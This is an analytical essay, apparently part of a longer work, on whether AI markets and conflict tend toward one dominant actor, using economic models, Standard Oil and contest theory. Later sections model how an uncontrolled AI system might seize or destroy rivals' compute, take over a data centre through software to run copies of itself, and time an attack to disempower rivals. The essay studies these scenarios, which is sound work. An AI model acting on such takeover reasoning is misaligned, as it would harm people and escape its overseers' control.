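In Cournot's model, the market sets the price. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that real firms set their own prices. If two firms sell the same product at the same unit cost and can each serve everyone, each gains by charging slightly less than the other, and the price falls until it covers only the unit cost. Neither firm can then pay its fixed cost, so the market has room for only one. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If a second factory opened, competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of building their factory.

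Limits on capacity can keep prices above cost even when firms compete on price. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) models two firms that first decide how much capacity to build, then see what the other has built, and then set prices. Suppose that customers stop buying at a price of 120 and that a unit of capacity costs 20. With unlimited capacity, price competition would push the price down to 20. In the two-stage game, each firm builds about 33 units and the price is about 53, exactly as in Cournot's model. A firm that undercut its rival would attract customers it had no capacity to serve. Building more capacity would not help either, because the extra output would lower the price of everything the firm sold.

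With a fixed cost of 900, both firms survive in the two-stage game, but neither covers its costs under unlimited price competition. A shortage of compute may therefore keep some developers in business that would fail if compute were plentiful. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra reported that prices for the leading models barely covered the cost of running them, which is close to Bertrand's outcome. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the AI business, describes a continuing risk of such low prices because the leading models are hard to tell apart and customers can easily switch between them. But a developer that has to ration its existing customers has little reason to cut prices to win new ones. If data-centre capacity catches up with demand, intense price competition could resume and the number of developers could fall.

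Kreps and Scheinkman warned against treating their two-stage game as a description of any important industry, because real competition has more stages. Their result also depends on which customers the firm with the lower price serves first. It can fail if one firm has lower costs, because that firm then has more to gain by pricing its rival out of the market.

### Locking up an input

A firm can also push a rival out by making the rival's supplies more expensive. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that this is often easier than a price war. The firm does not have to sell at a loss and hope to earn the money back later, and it can profit even if the rival stays.

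The two firms each earn 1,111 before a fixed cost of 900. If firm A signs exclusive contracts for the cheapest data centres, B has to rent elsewhere, which raises its unit cost by 20. B cuts its output, the price rises, and A expands. A now earns 1,600 before the fixed cost and B earns 400. A therefore gains from the contracts if they cost less than 489. B can no longer cover its fixed cost, so it will do better to leave than to pay for the next model. A would then be the only seller and earn 2,500.

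The tactic works only if it raises the rival's costs more than those of the firm using it. If A's unit cost also rises by 20, perhaps because its purchases drive up the price of all data centres, A's profit falls by 400 to 711. In this example, A gains only if its unit cost rises by less than half as much as B's.

AI developers depend on several inputs that few companies supply. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, therefore looks for market power separately in chips, electricity and the other inputs, but warns that a high market share alone does not prove it. Korinek and Vipra think that early leaders have secured scarce compute, data and staff before rivals could. They also worried that Microsoft, which in 2024 was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and also developed competing models, could use its control over cloud access to stifle OpenAI as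 a competitor. The worry had some basis, but OpenAI has since ended this dependence by turning to Oracle and others.

Reserving capacity to keep rivals out is hard to tell from ordinary prudence, because a developer that reserves two gigawatts has the same effect on latecomers whatever its motive. Idle capacity would be better evidence of an intent to exclude, since a developer that wanted the chips for itself would use them or rent them out. The effect on latecomers fades as higher prices lead suppliers to build more, but a latecomer could easily miss several generations of models while it waits.

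### When a lead grows by itself

The argument so far gives no advantage to the actor that is ahead. For a relative lead to grow by itself, resources must help to produce more resources, and more than proportionally. Suppose an actor with resources *R* adds *k* × *R*^(1 + *b*) each year, where *k* is a constant. Its growth rate is then *k* × *R*^*b*. If *b* is above 0, larger actors have higher growth rates, and if *b* is below 0, they have lower ones.

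Let A start with 200 units of compute and B with 100, and choose *k* so that B grows by 10% in the first year.

| *b* | A after one year | B after one year | A's lead as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 110 | 2.18, up from 2 |
| 0 | 220 | 110 | 2, unchanged |
| −1 | 210 | 110 | 1.91 |

At *b* = 0, A gains more units than B each year but stays exactly twice as large, so its absolute lead can widen for decades without bringing it any closer to controlling everything. With *b* above 0, a small lead eventually becomes overwhelming. In that case the formula also gives infinite resources after a finite time, so something must bring *b* down before then.

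The starting position matters less when growth rates differ for other reasons, such as better management or easier access to power. If A has twice B's compute and grows by 50% a year while B doubles every year, B overtakes A in the third year. If A starts only 10% ahead but doubles every year while B grows by 50%, A is 4.6 times as large as B after five years and almost 20 times as large after ten. A developer that has fallen behind needs to grow faster to catch up, and investors will sometimes fund that growth.

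Several things could push *b* above 0 in AI, including data from users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a "flywheel" in which use of an AI system produces data that improve it, which attracts more use. If the data improve the system quickly enough relative to how fast they go stale, the market tips towards a single supplier. According to the paper, human feedback and synthetic data (generated by AI systems themselves) have made such tipping more likely.

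Goldstein and Salib doubt that having many users gives a developer much advantage. They argue that progress since late 2024 has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Developers now compete to build good practice environments, and a large number of customers helps little with that. Korinek and Vipra add a theoretical result from the economist Joshua Gans, that feedback from user data can favour the firm that is behind if extra data are worth less and less. Goldstein and Salib seem closer to the truth about users, but synthetic data and practice both require chips, so the advantage may move from the developer with the most users to the one with the most hardware.

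The use of AI in AI research is a more likely cause of concentration. A laboratory with better models can use them to write code and run experiments, and so build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and think it could let the leader keep pulling further ahead as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

### What a runaway leader would need

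Even with such a loop, a leader would become a singleton only if it started with some lead, each round of improvement made the next at least as easy in proportion (*b* is not below 0), and the rounds were short compared with the lead. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and that every developer improves at the same rate. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

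Training a successor model has often taken about three to six months. At that speed, a developer with a six-month lead can train one or two successors before a rival reaches the leader's starting point. Building new chips and power plants takes longer. An AI system might improve faster by learning continually from its own work, as people do, or by improving the software around it without retraining the underlying model. Such improvements could take days, but nobody knows how far they would go before a new training run was necessary.

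The leader must then turn its advantage into control before others catch up. Sabotaging rival laboratories with cyberattacks would probably be the fastest way, but its success depends on whether attackers are stronger than defenders. Buying up the chip supply takes money the leader would first have to earn, and winning political power takes years. Rivals can also notice and join forces, and the leader would then have to be stronger than all of them combined.

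These conditions are hard to meet, and current evidence counts against some of them. Capability rises slowly with training compute. If a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, ten times the compute lowers the error by only 11%. This suggests that *b* is below 0, but the inference is weak because a small fall in error may be worth a great deal. A system that makes one mistake in a thousand steps can finish jobs that one that makes ten cannot. A runaway leader seems unlikely while rivals are months apart and training takes months, but either could change.

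### Why AI firms might outgrow human ones

An actor could gain a large share of the economy through better organisation, even without a sudden jump in AI capability. Many industries have economies of scale, yet companies tend to stop growing at some size because the people in them pursue their own interests, hide information, and need supervisors who themselves need supervising. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that these internal costs grow faster than the number of people and limit how large companies grow. A company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive would avoid most of these costs and could absorb one industry after another. Dai also suggested that a country might put its whole productive economy under copies of one system and outcompete countries that refused to.

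Researchers at Google DeepMind have since built a formal model that comes close to this argument. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they build on each other's work. In their numerical example, a firm's most productive size is

best size = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1

where *y* measures coordination. People have a *y* of 0.75, which gives a best size of six workers. At 0.95 it is 34, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once *y* passes 1 there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. Competence does not appear in the formula at all. AI systems could become far better than people at every task while their firms stayed small, and a modest further gain in coordination could then tip the market towards a few giants. Later still, those giants might employ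 fewer AI workers, because fewer would be enough to saturate the market.

AI systems have not coordinated well. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Imas and colleagues expect some of these results to improve, since copies of one model can pass complete working files to one another without losing information the way people do when they hand over work. They present their scenarios as consequences of assumptions, not as forecasts.

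The example assumes that a firm can run any number of copies at a fixed price for compute. If chips are scarce, a firm that tried to expand without limit would bid up their price, and its size would depend on how much compute it could get. Scarcity could then limit the very large firms that good coordination makes possible, or it could equally let whoever had already secured compute dominate the market.

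If five developers had equally loyal AI workers, all five could coordinate easily and grow, and Dai's argument gives no reason to expect any particular one to win. This objection holds only if economies of scale run out at some size. If they never do, the largest of the five can undersell the others, or two of them can gain by merging, and the process ends with one firm. The limit on growth that Dai describes is real in human companies, but removing it would not by itself let a firm grow indefinitely. Even loyal workers in a giant AI firm would still have to find out what customers want and what each supplier has.

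### Followers, leaks and specialists

Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a runaway leader in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said that progress usually comes from many small improvements spread over many groups, and that a project that shares and trades with others will tend to beat one that works alone. An isolated leader has to make everything itself, which no developer does today, not even Google.

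*Organizing Intelligence* illustrates the case for specialisation with a numerical example. A coder has a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. On a task that needs both skills, each has a competence of only 1.8 alone, but a balanced team of the two has a competence of 5. An AI system with a skill of 4 at both would outperform each person in the economy but not the team. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. By the same reasoning, several specialised AI developers might together outperform a stronger general one. But a large developer can also train its own specialists and copy them at little cost. Specialisation therefore protects small firms best where the skill comes from something a large developer cannot copy, such as a hospital's records or a long relationship with a chip factory.

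Ideas leak as well, through published papers, departing employees and the products themselves. Korinek and Vipra write that laboratories published their methods quite freely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and have since become more secretive. Leaks through products are harder to stop, because a competitor can study what a model does and sometimes train on its answers. Capability also becomes cheaper over time. Between March 2023 and November 2024, OpenAI's cost per unit of output from its GPT-4 models fell by 92%, while the models improved.

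Goldstein and Salib base their case against natural monopoly on such followers. Openly available models, they write, consistently match the frontier of about six months earlier and cost a fraction as much to train. Their example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. More efficient training probably explains only part of the saving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, a follower that waits six months needs about 42% less compute. The rest of the saving could come from skipping experiments that failed for the leader or learning from the leader's answers. Published costs can also mislead because they usually cover the final training run but not the trial runs before it.

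In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed models by about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so followers may not have sped up by that much. A short lag also does not guarantee a small gap, because models three months apart can have quite different uses when progress is fast, and a developer may keep its best model to itself for months before anyone can start to copy it.

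In the entry model's terms, followers face a lower fixed cost and sell a slightly worse product. This should produce a few developers at the frontier and many more behind them, which roughly matches the current market. Fast followers also reduce the leader's profits. If a training run costs $6 billion and rivals match the result after six months, the leader has to earn about $1 billion a month above operating costs to recover that expense before they catch up. Goldstein and Salib accept that some market power may be necessary to pay for innovation, and describe a possible future in which AI companies have huge revenues and very thin margins.

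This argument is deliberately limited to the market for general-purpose models and leaves out the markets for chips, electricity and cloud computing. A company that downloads a free model avoids the fixed cost of training but still has to compete with everyone else for the compute to run it. Open-weight models make it unlikely that only one developer will be able to build advanced AI, but they do much less to prevent a few owners of compute from deciding who can run it at scale.

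### Standard Oil

American oil refining in the late nineteenth century is the closest historical case of a leader that gained control of an industry through its inputs. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Cleveland in 1870, with about a tenth of the country's refining capacity. In early 1872 Standard joined the South Improvement Company, a secret arrangement between a few refiners and the main railroads. Under the plan, the railroads would raise freight rates for everyone, refund part of the money to the member refiners, and also pay them a share of what other refiners paid to ship their oil.

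Oil producers found out and boycotted the members, and the arrangement collapsed that spring. By then Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland within about six weeks. The purchases gave it roughly a quarter of American refining and more traffic to use in bargaining with the railroads. By 1880 its share was around 90%. Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, attribute this rise to transport, because it was much harder to enter the railroad business than refining. Standard moved its shipments between railroads to keep each one's share of the traffic stable, and they rewarded it with lower rates than its rivals could get. Standard also had economies of scale. After 1882 it closed many small refineries and concentrated production in a few large ones.

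For a while Standard could deal with new supply by buying it. When drillers found a large field around Lima, Ohio, in 1885, Standard bought wells there and built refineries for the sulphurous oil. It could not do this everywhere. The Spindletop gusher of 1901 opened the Texas Gulf Coast, where Standard faced hostile state law and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco had their own fields, pipelines and investors. Production also boomed in California, Kansas and Oklahoma. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65% when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Its lead had grown ninefold in ten years, but then shrank for a decade or more as the supply of crude outgrew what one company could control.

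The Standard Oil case supports the argument about inputs better than the argument about compounding. Size helped Standard win better freight rates, which helped it grow larger, but this cycle depended on a few railroads and one main oil region, and it weakened when new fields opened. The nearest equivalents for AI would be new chip makers or new places with spare electricity, which are slower to appear. A drilling crew could find oil by luck in a few weeks, but a firm trying to rival TSMC needs years, enormous capital and knowledge that TSMC guards closely.

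Some differences between oil and AI make dominance harder to keep in AI, and others make it easier. A rival can download an open-weight model at no cost, whereas nobody could copy a barrel of Standard's kerosene, and hoarded chips lose value as better ones arrive. But an AI developer can use its product to help build the next model, while Standard, like its competitors, had to wait for its engineers to design better refineries. Thirty years passed between Standard's peak and its break-up, which gave geologists, investors and courts plenty of time to respond. If AI research speeds up enough, a leader could secure its position before the first new factory opens.

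## When taking a rival's resources pays

Standard Oil could buy or undercut its rivals, but it could not seize their refineries by force, because American courts and police protected them. States face no such restraint, and neither would AI systems beyond anyone's control, so these systems could also gain compute or energy by force, theft or sabotage. Whether they would benefit depends largely on the decisiveness of conflict, which is how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in resources won.

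### The contest success function

Economists describe such struggles with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's winnings for any combination of fighting efforts. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying:

A's share / B's share = (A's effort / B's effort)^*m*

A share can be a portion of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) applies the formula to wars, lawsuits, strikes and quarrels between siblings. The exponent *m* measures how decisive the conflict is. If A commits twice the resources B does, the odds in A's favour are 1.4 to 1 when *m* is 0.5, 2 to 1 when *m* is 1, and 4 to 1 when *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the chance that the side with more resources committed wins approaches 100%.

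Suppose A holds 60% of the world's compute and B holds 40%. In each round, both spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and all the compute is at stake.

| Decisiveness *m* | A's share at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |

With *m* = 2, each round squares the odds. They start at 1.5 to 1 and rise to 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6. With *m* = 0.5, each round takes their square root, so A's advantage shrinks towards zero. Economic leads can compound too, but here everything A gains comes out of B's stock.

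Hirshleifer (2000) concluded in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that each success makes the next more likely, so one side will probably become dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low. How long this takes depends on how much is at stake in each round. If the two sides contest only a tenth of the compute each round, A needs eight rounds to reach 69%, which gives B more time to find allies or build more compute.

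### Why the weaker side may fight harder

The table assumes that both sides fight with the same fraction of their resources, but Hirshleifer's main model lets each side choose its own fraction. In *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Caruso works through a simple version in which each actor divides its resources between production and fighting. Their combined output goes into a common pot, which they split according to the contest success function with *m* = 1.

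If A has 60 units and B has 40, each spends 25 on fighting. That leaves A with 35 for production and B with 15, so the pot holds 50 and each takes 25. They fight equally hard because one more unit of fighting would win either side the same extra share of the pot and reduce its production by one unit.

B started with two-thirds of A's resources and ended with the same income, after putting 63% of its resources into the struggle while A put in only 42%. The paradox in *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) is that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. Hirshleifer's historical examples include the Vietnam War and the nomadic tribes that preyed on richer cities and empires.

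B gains only relative to A, however. If neither side fought and each kept what it produced, A would have 60 and B would have 40. In this version of the model, B ends up with more by fighting than it would have in peace only if A starts with more than three times B's resources. Beyond that point, B puts all its resources into fighting, and A's greater wealth begins to affect the result. In the next table, A starts with 80 and B with 20, a ratio of 4 to 1.

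| Decisiveness *m* | A spends on fighting | B spends on fighting | A's income | B's income | Ratio of incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 34.6 | 15.1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 41.8 | 7.6 | 5.5 to 1 |

With *m* = 1, B ends up with more than the 20 units it started with, but with *m* = 4, fighting hard no longer stops A from increasing its lead. Hirshleifer concluded more generally that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when decisiveness is high enough. If the weaker side can choose to fight harder, that threshold is well above 1, the value at which the leader starts to pull away in the fixed-fraction example.

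The common-pot assumption exaggerates how exposed AI developers are today, since Google does not have to defend its yearly output against Anthropic by force. The model better fits rival states or AI systems outside anyone's control. Even for developers, it gives a reason to expect more theft and sabotage from actors that have fallen behind than their size would suggest.

### When several independent actors can last

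Economists call it anarchy when actors seize and defend resources with no authority to regulate them. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) argued that anarchy need not be chaotic. A reprint of the paper (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) gives the examples of gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners facing claim jumpers in California, and male elephant seals. Each contestant balances producing against fighting, and the division of territory can stay stable for a long time.

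Hirshleifer set two conditions for anarchy to last. Decisiveness must be low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, and every contestant's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy can give way to hierarchy, with some actor in charge. It can also dissolve into what he called amorphy, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. For example, fish in the open sea eat what they find and keep no territory. Data centres stay in one place and somebody always holds them, so hierarchy is the more likely danger for compute.

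The two conditions affect each other, because actors put more resources into fighting when conflict is more decisive, which leaves them less to live on. Suppose the actors with 60 and 40 units each need an income of 20 to survive. With *m* = 1, each earns 25 and both survive. With *m* = 2, each puts 33 units into fighting and earns only 17, so neither survives.

Adding actors lowers incomes even faster. If equal actors compete for 100 units and *m* is 1, two of them earn 25 each, three earn 11, four earn 6.3 and five earn 4. If the survival minimum is 5, at most four can survive. A fixed cost limits the number of firms in a market in a similar way, but here fighting uses up income without giving customers a better product. Advanced AI developers have a high survival minimum because they must keep paying for new models. They might therefore fail Hirshleifer's income condition even if conflict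 among them were not very decisive.

### Peace and surrender

Under Tullock's formula, complete disarmament is never a Nash equilibrium. If neither side spends anything, they share the prize equally, but either could then take all of it by spending a penny. Hirshleifer considered this a flaw, because rivals do sometimes leave each other alone. In his 1989 paper he proposed a second formula, in which winnings depend on the difference between the two efforts:

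A's share = 1/(1 + *e*^(*k* × (B's effort − A's effort)))

Here *k* measures how much a given difference in spending on the fight matters. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each side and *k* is 0.04. If neither fights, each gets 50. If A alone spends 10, it wins 59.9 and keeps 49.9 after subtracting the 10, so it does slightly better by staying at peace. The same holds for B, and mutual disarmament is an equilibrium.

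One side may also give up. If the prize is worth 400 to A and 100 to B, A spends about 66 and B spends nothing. A takes 93% of the prize. B keeps 7%, which leaves it better off than if it had spent anything on resisting.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides are fully informed. The difference formula fits better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, or the winner gets tired or distracted. Conflict between AI developers would probably have some of these features. A developer that loses a data centre may still have copies of its model in several others, and an attacker may not know where they all are. The chance of missing some of a target's resources makes a small military advantage less useful and peace easier to keep.

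### The lag-attack-defence model

Contest success functions compare the two sides at one moment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein were more interested in timing, because the first AI system able to attack might strike before any other was ready. Their lag-attack-defence model has three main quantities. Attack time is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an unprepared rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to protect itself, and lag is how much later the rival began. A single actor remains if

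attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the rival is 90 days behind and needs 20 days to build its defences. It will be safe on day 110, so an attack succeeds only if it takes less than 110 days. If the attack takes less than 90 days, nothing the rival does can save it, because the attack comes before the rival has started. The time a system needs after its creation before it can act does not matter, because it delays both sides equally.

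Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed and calculate the chance that the inequality holds. They don't state a unit for their two cases, but the durations can be read as days.

| Lag (mean, standard deviation) | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one actor remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 3 | 6, 1 | 3, 1 | Almost 1 |
| 15, 3 | 30, 3 | 3, 1 | About 0.003 |

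In the first case, the attack is ready about 57 days before the defence. In the second, the defence is ready about 12 days before the attack, and the combined standard deviation is only 4.4 days, so the attacker has just a 0.3% chance of winning. This result depends heavily on the small standard deviations. If all three were 10 days, the attacker's chance in the second case would rise to about 24%, and even 10 days implies a lot of confidence about the timing of something that has never happened.

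A rougher method is to assign probabilities to the possible orderings of lag, attack time and defence time, without estimating the durations themselves, and then add up the probabilities of the orderings in which the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give illustrative probabilities for someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks to take days, and these add up to a 92% or greater chance of a single survivor. They provisionally think that both the lag and the defence time are fairly likely to exceed the attack time.

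That judgement seems too favourable to the attacker. In the model, a rival cannot begin its defence until it has an advanced system of its own, but people can secure networks, divide up access and guard buildings long before then. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves recommend getting such a head start with automated tools that find and repair security flaws. Enough preparation could bring the rival's remaining defence time close to zero and even cancel some of its lag.

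### When attacking is a choice

In the basic model the leader always attacks if it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh the odds against the stakes. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of victory is greater than

(value of peace − value of failure)/(value of victory − value of failure)

If victory is worth 100, peace 60 and failure 0, the leader should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If a failed attack still leaves it with 50, a chance above 20% is enough. If failure is no worse than peace, any chance of winning is enough. Lost trade and retaliation make failure worse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, and that defenders will nearly always defend, since one caught unprepared never gets another chance.

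Their conclusion about attackers depends on victory being worth far more than peace. Victory would be worth that much to a system that wants everything and expects its rival to get in the way. But a rival can also be useful. SpaceX earns billions of dollars by renting chips to Anthropic, and would lose that income if it destroyed Anthropic. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest another way to narrow the gap between the value of victory and the value of peace: building systems that can fully satisfy their goals with limited resources.

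The laggard could also strike first. Its attack on a leader that is building defences succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30, the attack succeeds only if the leader's defences take more than 45 days to build. The laggard is also vulnerable while it prepares an attack, so it will usually prefer to defend.

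A system may not know whether it is ahead. Suppose that two systems are six months apart, an attack takes three months and a defence takes one. Only the leader's attack would succeed. A system that gives itself a 50% chance of being the leader therefore puts its chance of winning at 50%, below the 60% it needed in the earlier example. The other system might also attack, which is a further reason to build defences.

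More rivals also make sole control harder. If an attacker has a 90% chance against each rival, and the chances are independent, it has a 66% chance of defeating four rivals and a 39% chance of defeating nine. It must also divide its resources among the attacks. But rivals that run the same chips and software may share a flaw, and one successful method could then work on all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that greater variety among systems would make a shared flaw less likely, though it might also make it harder to find one method that keeps them all safe for people.

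Relative strength plays no part in these calculations, which depend only on whether an attack arrives in time. Bostrom thought it would matter. He imagined a project with a six-month lead whose system takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. It would become strongly superintelligent three months before its rival began driving most of its own improvement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a contest success function could add strength to their model. If fighting effort is proportional to capability and decisiveness, *m*, is 2, a six-month lead gives the leader odds of 2 to 1 when capability doubles every year and about 4,000 to 1 when it doubles every month. Even with *m* = 0.5, monthly doubling gives odds of 8 to 1. Low decisiveness therefore protects well against a modest leader but much less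 against one that is improving very fast.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base their view of attack and defence mainly on cybersecurity. They draw on research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that the advantage can move from attackers to defenders as both sides invest more. To see why, suppose a piece of software has ten security flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The defender repairs the ones it finds, and the attacker needs one that is still open.

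| Flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% |

A defender gains almost nothing from finding flaws until it has found nearly all of them, and then it becomes safe. AI systems that search code cheaply and thoroughly could therefore favour defence in the long run, even if they help attackers at first. If both sides use similar AI systems, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first, and defenders can search their own code before they release it. However, repairs take time to reach every machine, and new software brings new flaws.

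Not everyone agrees that attackers currently have the advantage. In 2017 Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science, technology and international security, argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on the skills of the organisations involved and on what each side stands to gain. She estimated that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran, though the attackers may still have thought it worth the money.

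Attackers probably have the advantage when they want to copy a model or disable a data centre, while defenders probably have it when attackers want to seize the chips and keep them. Copying a model takes only brief access, but the thief still needs chips to run it, and the owner keeps the original. Disabling a site is easier than capturing it, since a large data centre is hard to hide and needs continuous power and cooling. Taking control of the chips and keeping it is the hardest of the three, because the owner can disconnect the site or cut its power once it notices. An owner can limit the damage from any one attack by spreading its chips over many sites, though the chips then work together less efficiently.

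That could change if AI produced new weapons. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, describes a state so far ahead in AI that it could disable other countries' armed forces, including their nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. In the contest success function, *m* would then be very high. The author's personal guesses are about a 17% chance that one nation ends up in control, 25% that several keep their power, and 58% that humanity suffers a catastrophe. One commenter objected that the essay assumes AI would give a state this much power before it became a danger to everyone. The author also expects that a state caught preparing such an advantage in secret would face threats, sabotage or a pre-emptive attack, so trying to win decisively could start a war that the state hoped to avoid.

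### Wars over rivers and oil

States have often had the chance to take their neighbours' resources, but they have done so less than one might expect. In *International Waters* (2003), Aaron Wolf, Shira Yoffe and Mark Giordano counted 1,831 dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. Of these, 1,228 were cooperative, 507 hostile and 96 neutral. Most of the hostility was verbal, and none of it was a formal war over water. Wolf also counted 37 disputes with acute violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours.

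Countries that share a river have unusually good reasons to cooperate. The river will keep running through both of them, and neither can move it. A downstream country that wanted to secure its supply by force might have to occupy all the territory up to the source. Chips are easier to move and soon become outdated, so rivals for compute have less of a lasting relationship to protect.

*The Oil Wars Myth* (Meierding, 2020) examined a century of conflicts and found that countries do not start major wars to take oil, even though it seems worth seizing because whoever controls a field can sell what it produces. Invasion damages the wells, occupation is expensive, other countries retaliate, and oil companies hesitate to invest in seized fields. Japan and Germany did go after oilfields in the Second World War, but the war was already under way. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 comes closest to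 a counterexample, though Meierding thinks Saddam Hussein acted largely because he believed the United States was trying to overthrow him. A coalition drove his army out within seven months, and the retreating troops set fire to more than 600 wells.

*The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, 2015) found a clearer effect of oil. Since the Second World War, conflict between neighbours has been more likely when one of them has oil, especially near the border. Where both have oil, conflict is more likely when one country's fields are much closer to the border than the other's. This is compatible with Meierding's findings, because oil can make clashes more frequent without being the reason for a major war, and she accepts that countries have fought minor skirmishes over it. The effect of distance also fits the contest success function,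 because a field near the border takes less effort to capture.

The obvious parallel for AI is Taiwan, where TSMC is based. China, which is much larger and claims the island, is about 100 miles away. But a chip factory is far more fragile than an oilfield. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, spare parts and software. An invader might still be content with a shutdown if its rivals depended on the factories more than it did.

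### What seized compute would be worth

Chips lose value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas land can feed people for centuries and oil stays useful underground. If an actor seized a tenth of the world's compute and added nothing to it, its share would fall to about 3% if the world total tripled in the next year, as it did in 2025. To stay ahead, the actor would need a steady supply of new chips from companies that might refuse to sell to it after the seizure.

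Captured chips also depend on people and systems that the attacker may not control, including engineers, software updates, replacement parts and a grid operator willing to keep supplying power. The price of renting chips limits how much captured ones are worth. At the $3,850 a month per chip that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in June 2026, renting 100,000 chips would cost about $4.6 billion a year. Seizing the same chips for a year would be the better bargain only if it cost less than that, including lost trade and retaliation. The limit does not apply if nobody will rent to the attacker at any price, as may happen to a country under export controls or an AI system with no legal standing.

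Speed could also make a short period of control valuable. An actor close to a breakthrough in AI research might gain more from three months of extra compute now than from three years of it later. An AI system that took over a data centre through software could start running copies of itself at once, without the garrison that an occupied oilfield needs. It would have to hold the chips only long enough to finish the work it took them for.

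Destroying a rival's compute may be more tempting than taking it. When two developers are racing to build the same technology, one can benefit almost as much from the other's loss as from its own gain. If A has 60 units and B has 40, A can reach a 75% share by capturing 15 of B's units intact or by destroying 20 of them. Destruction is usually easier, and it does not matter that the chips would have been obsolete in a few years. Wars over rivers and oil are a poor guide, because a country that wants more water or fuel gains none by ruining its neighbour's supply.

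## Why rivals may fail to agree on a division

A fight over compute leaves less for the two sides to share, and both can know this before it starts. If they could roughly foresee the outcome, they could divide the chips that way at once and keep whatever the fight would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines what prevents governments from reaching such a settlement.

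### Room for a bargain

Suppose that A and B both claim the same 100 units of compute. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a fight, and fighting costs each side the equivalent of 10 units. Each therefore expects 40 from fighting. Any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units leaves both better off than a fight would. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs A and B the fractions *c*A and *c*B of the prize, both prefer any division in which

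*p* − *c*A < A's share < *p* + *c*B

The range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for agreement. Unequal strength shifts this range but does not eliminate it. If A has an 80% chance of winning, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 70 and 90 units to a fight. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader compares its odds of winning with a fixed value of peace, but in Fearon's model the weaker side can make peace more valuable to the leader by offering it more.

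If both sides care only about who is ahead, no division is better for both than a fight. Rivals racing to build a decisive technology might come close to this. In most disputes over chips and power, some division would be better for both, because each side has uses for compute besides beating the other.

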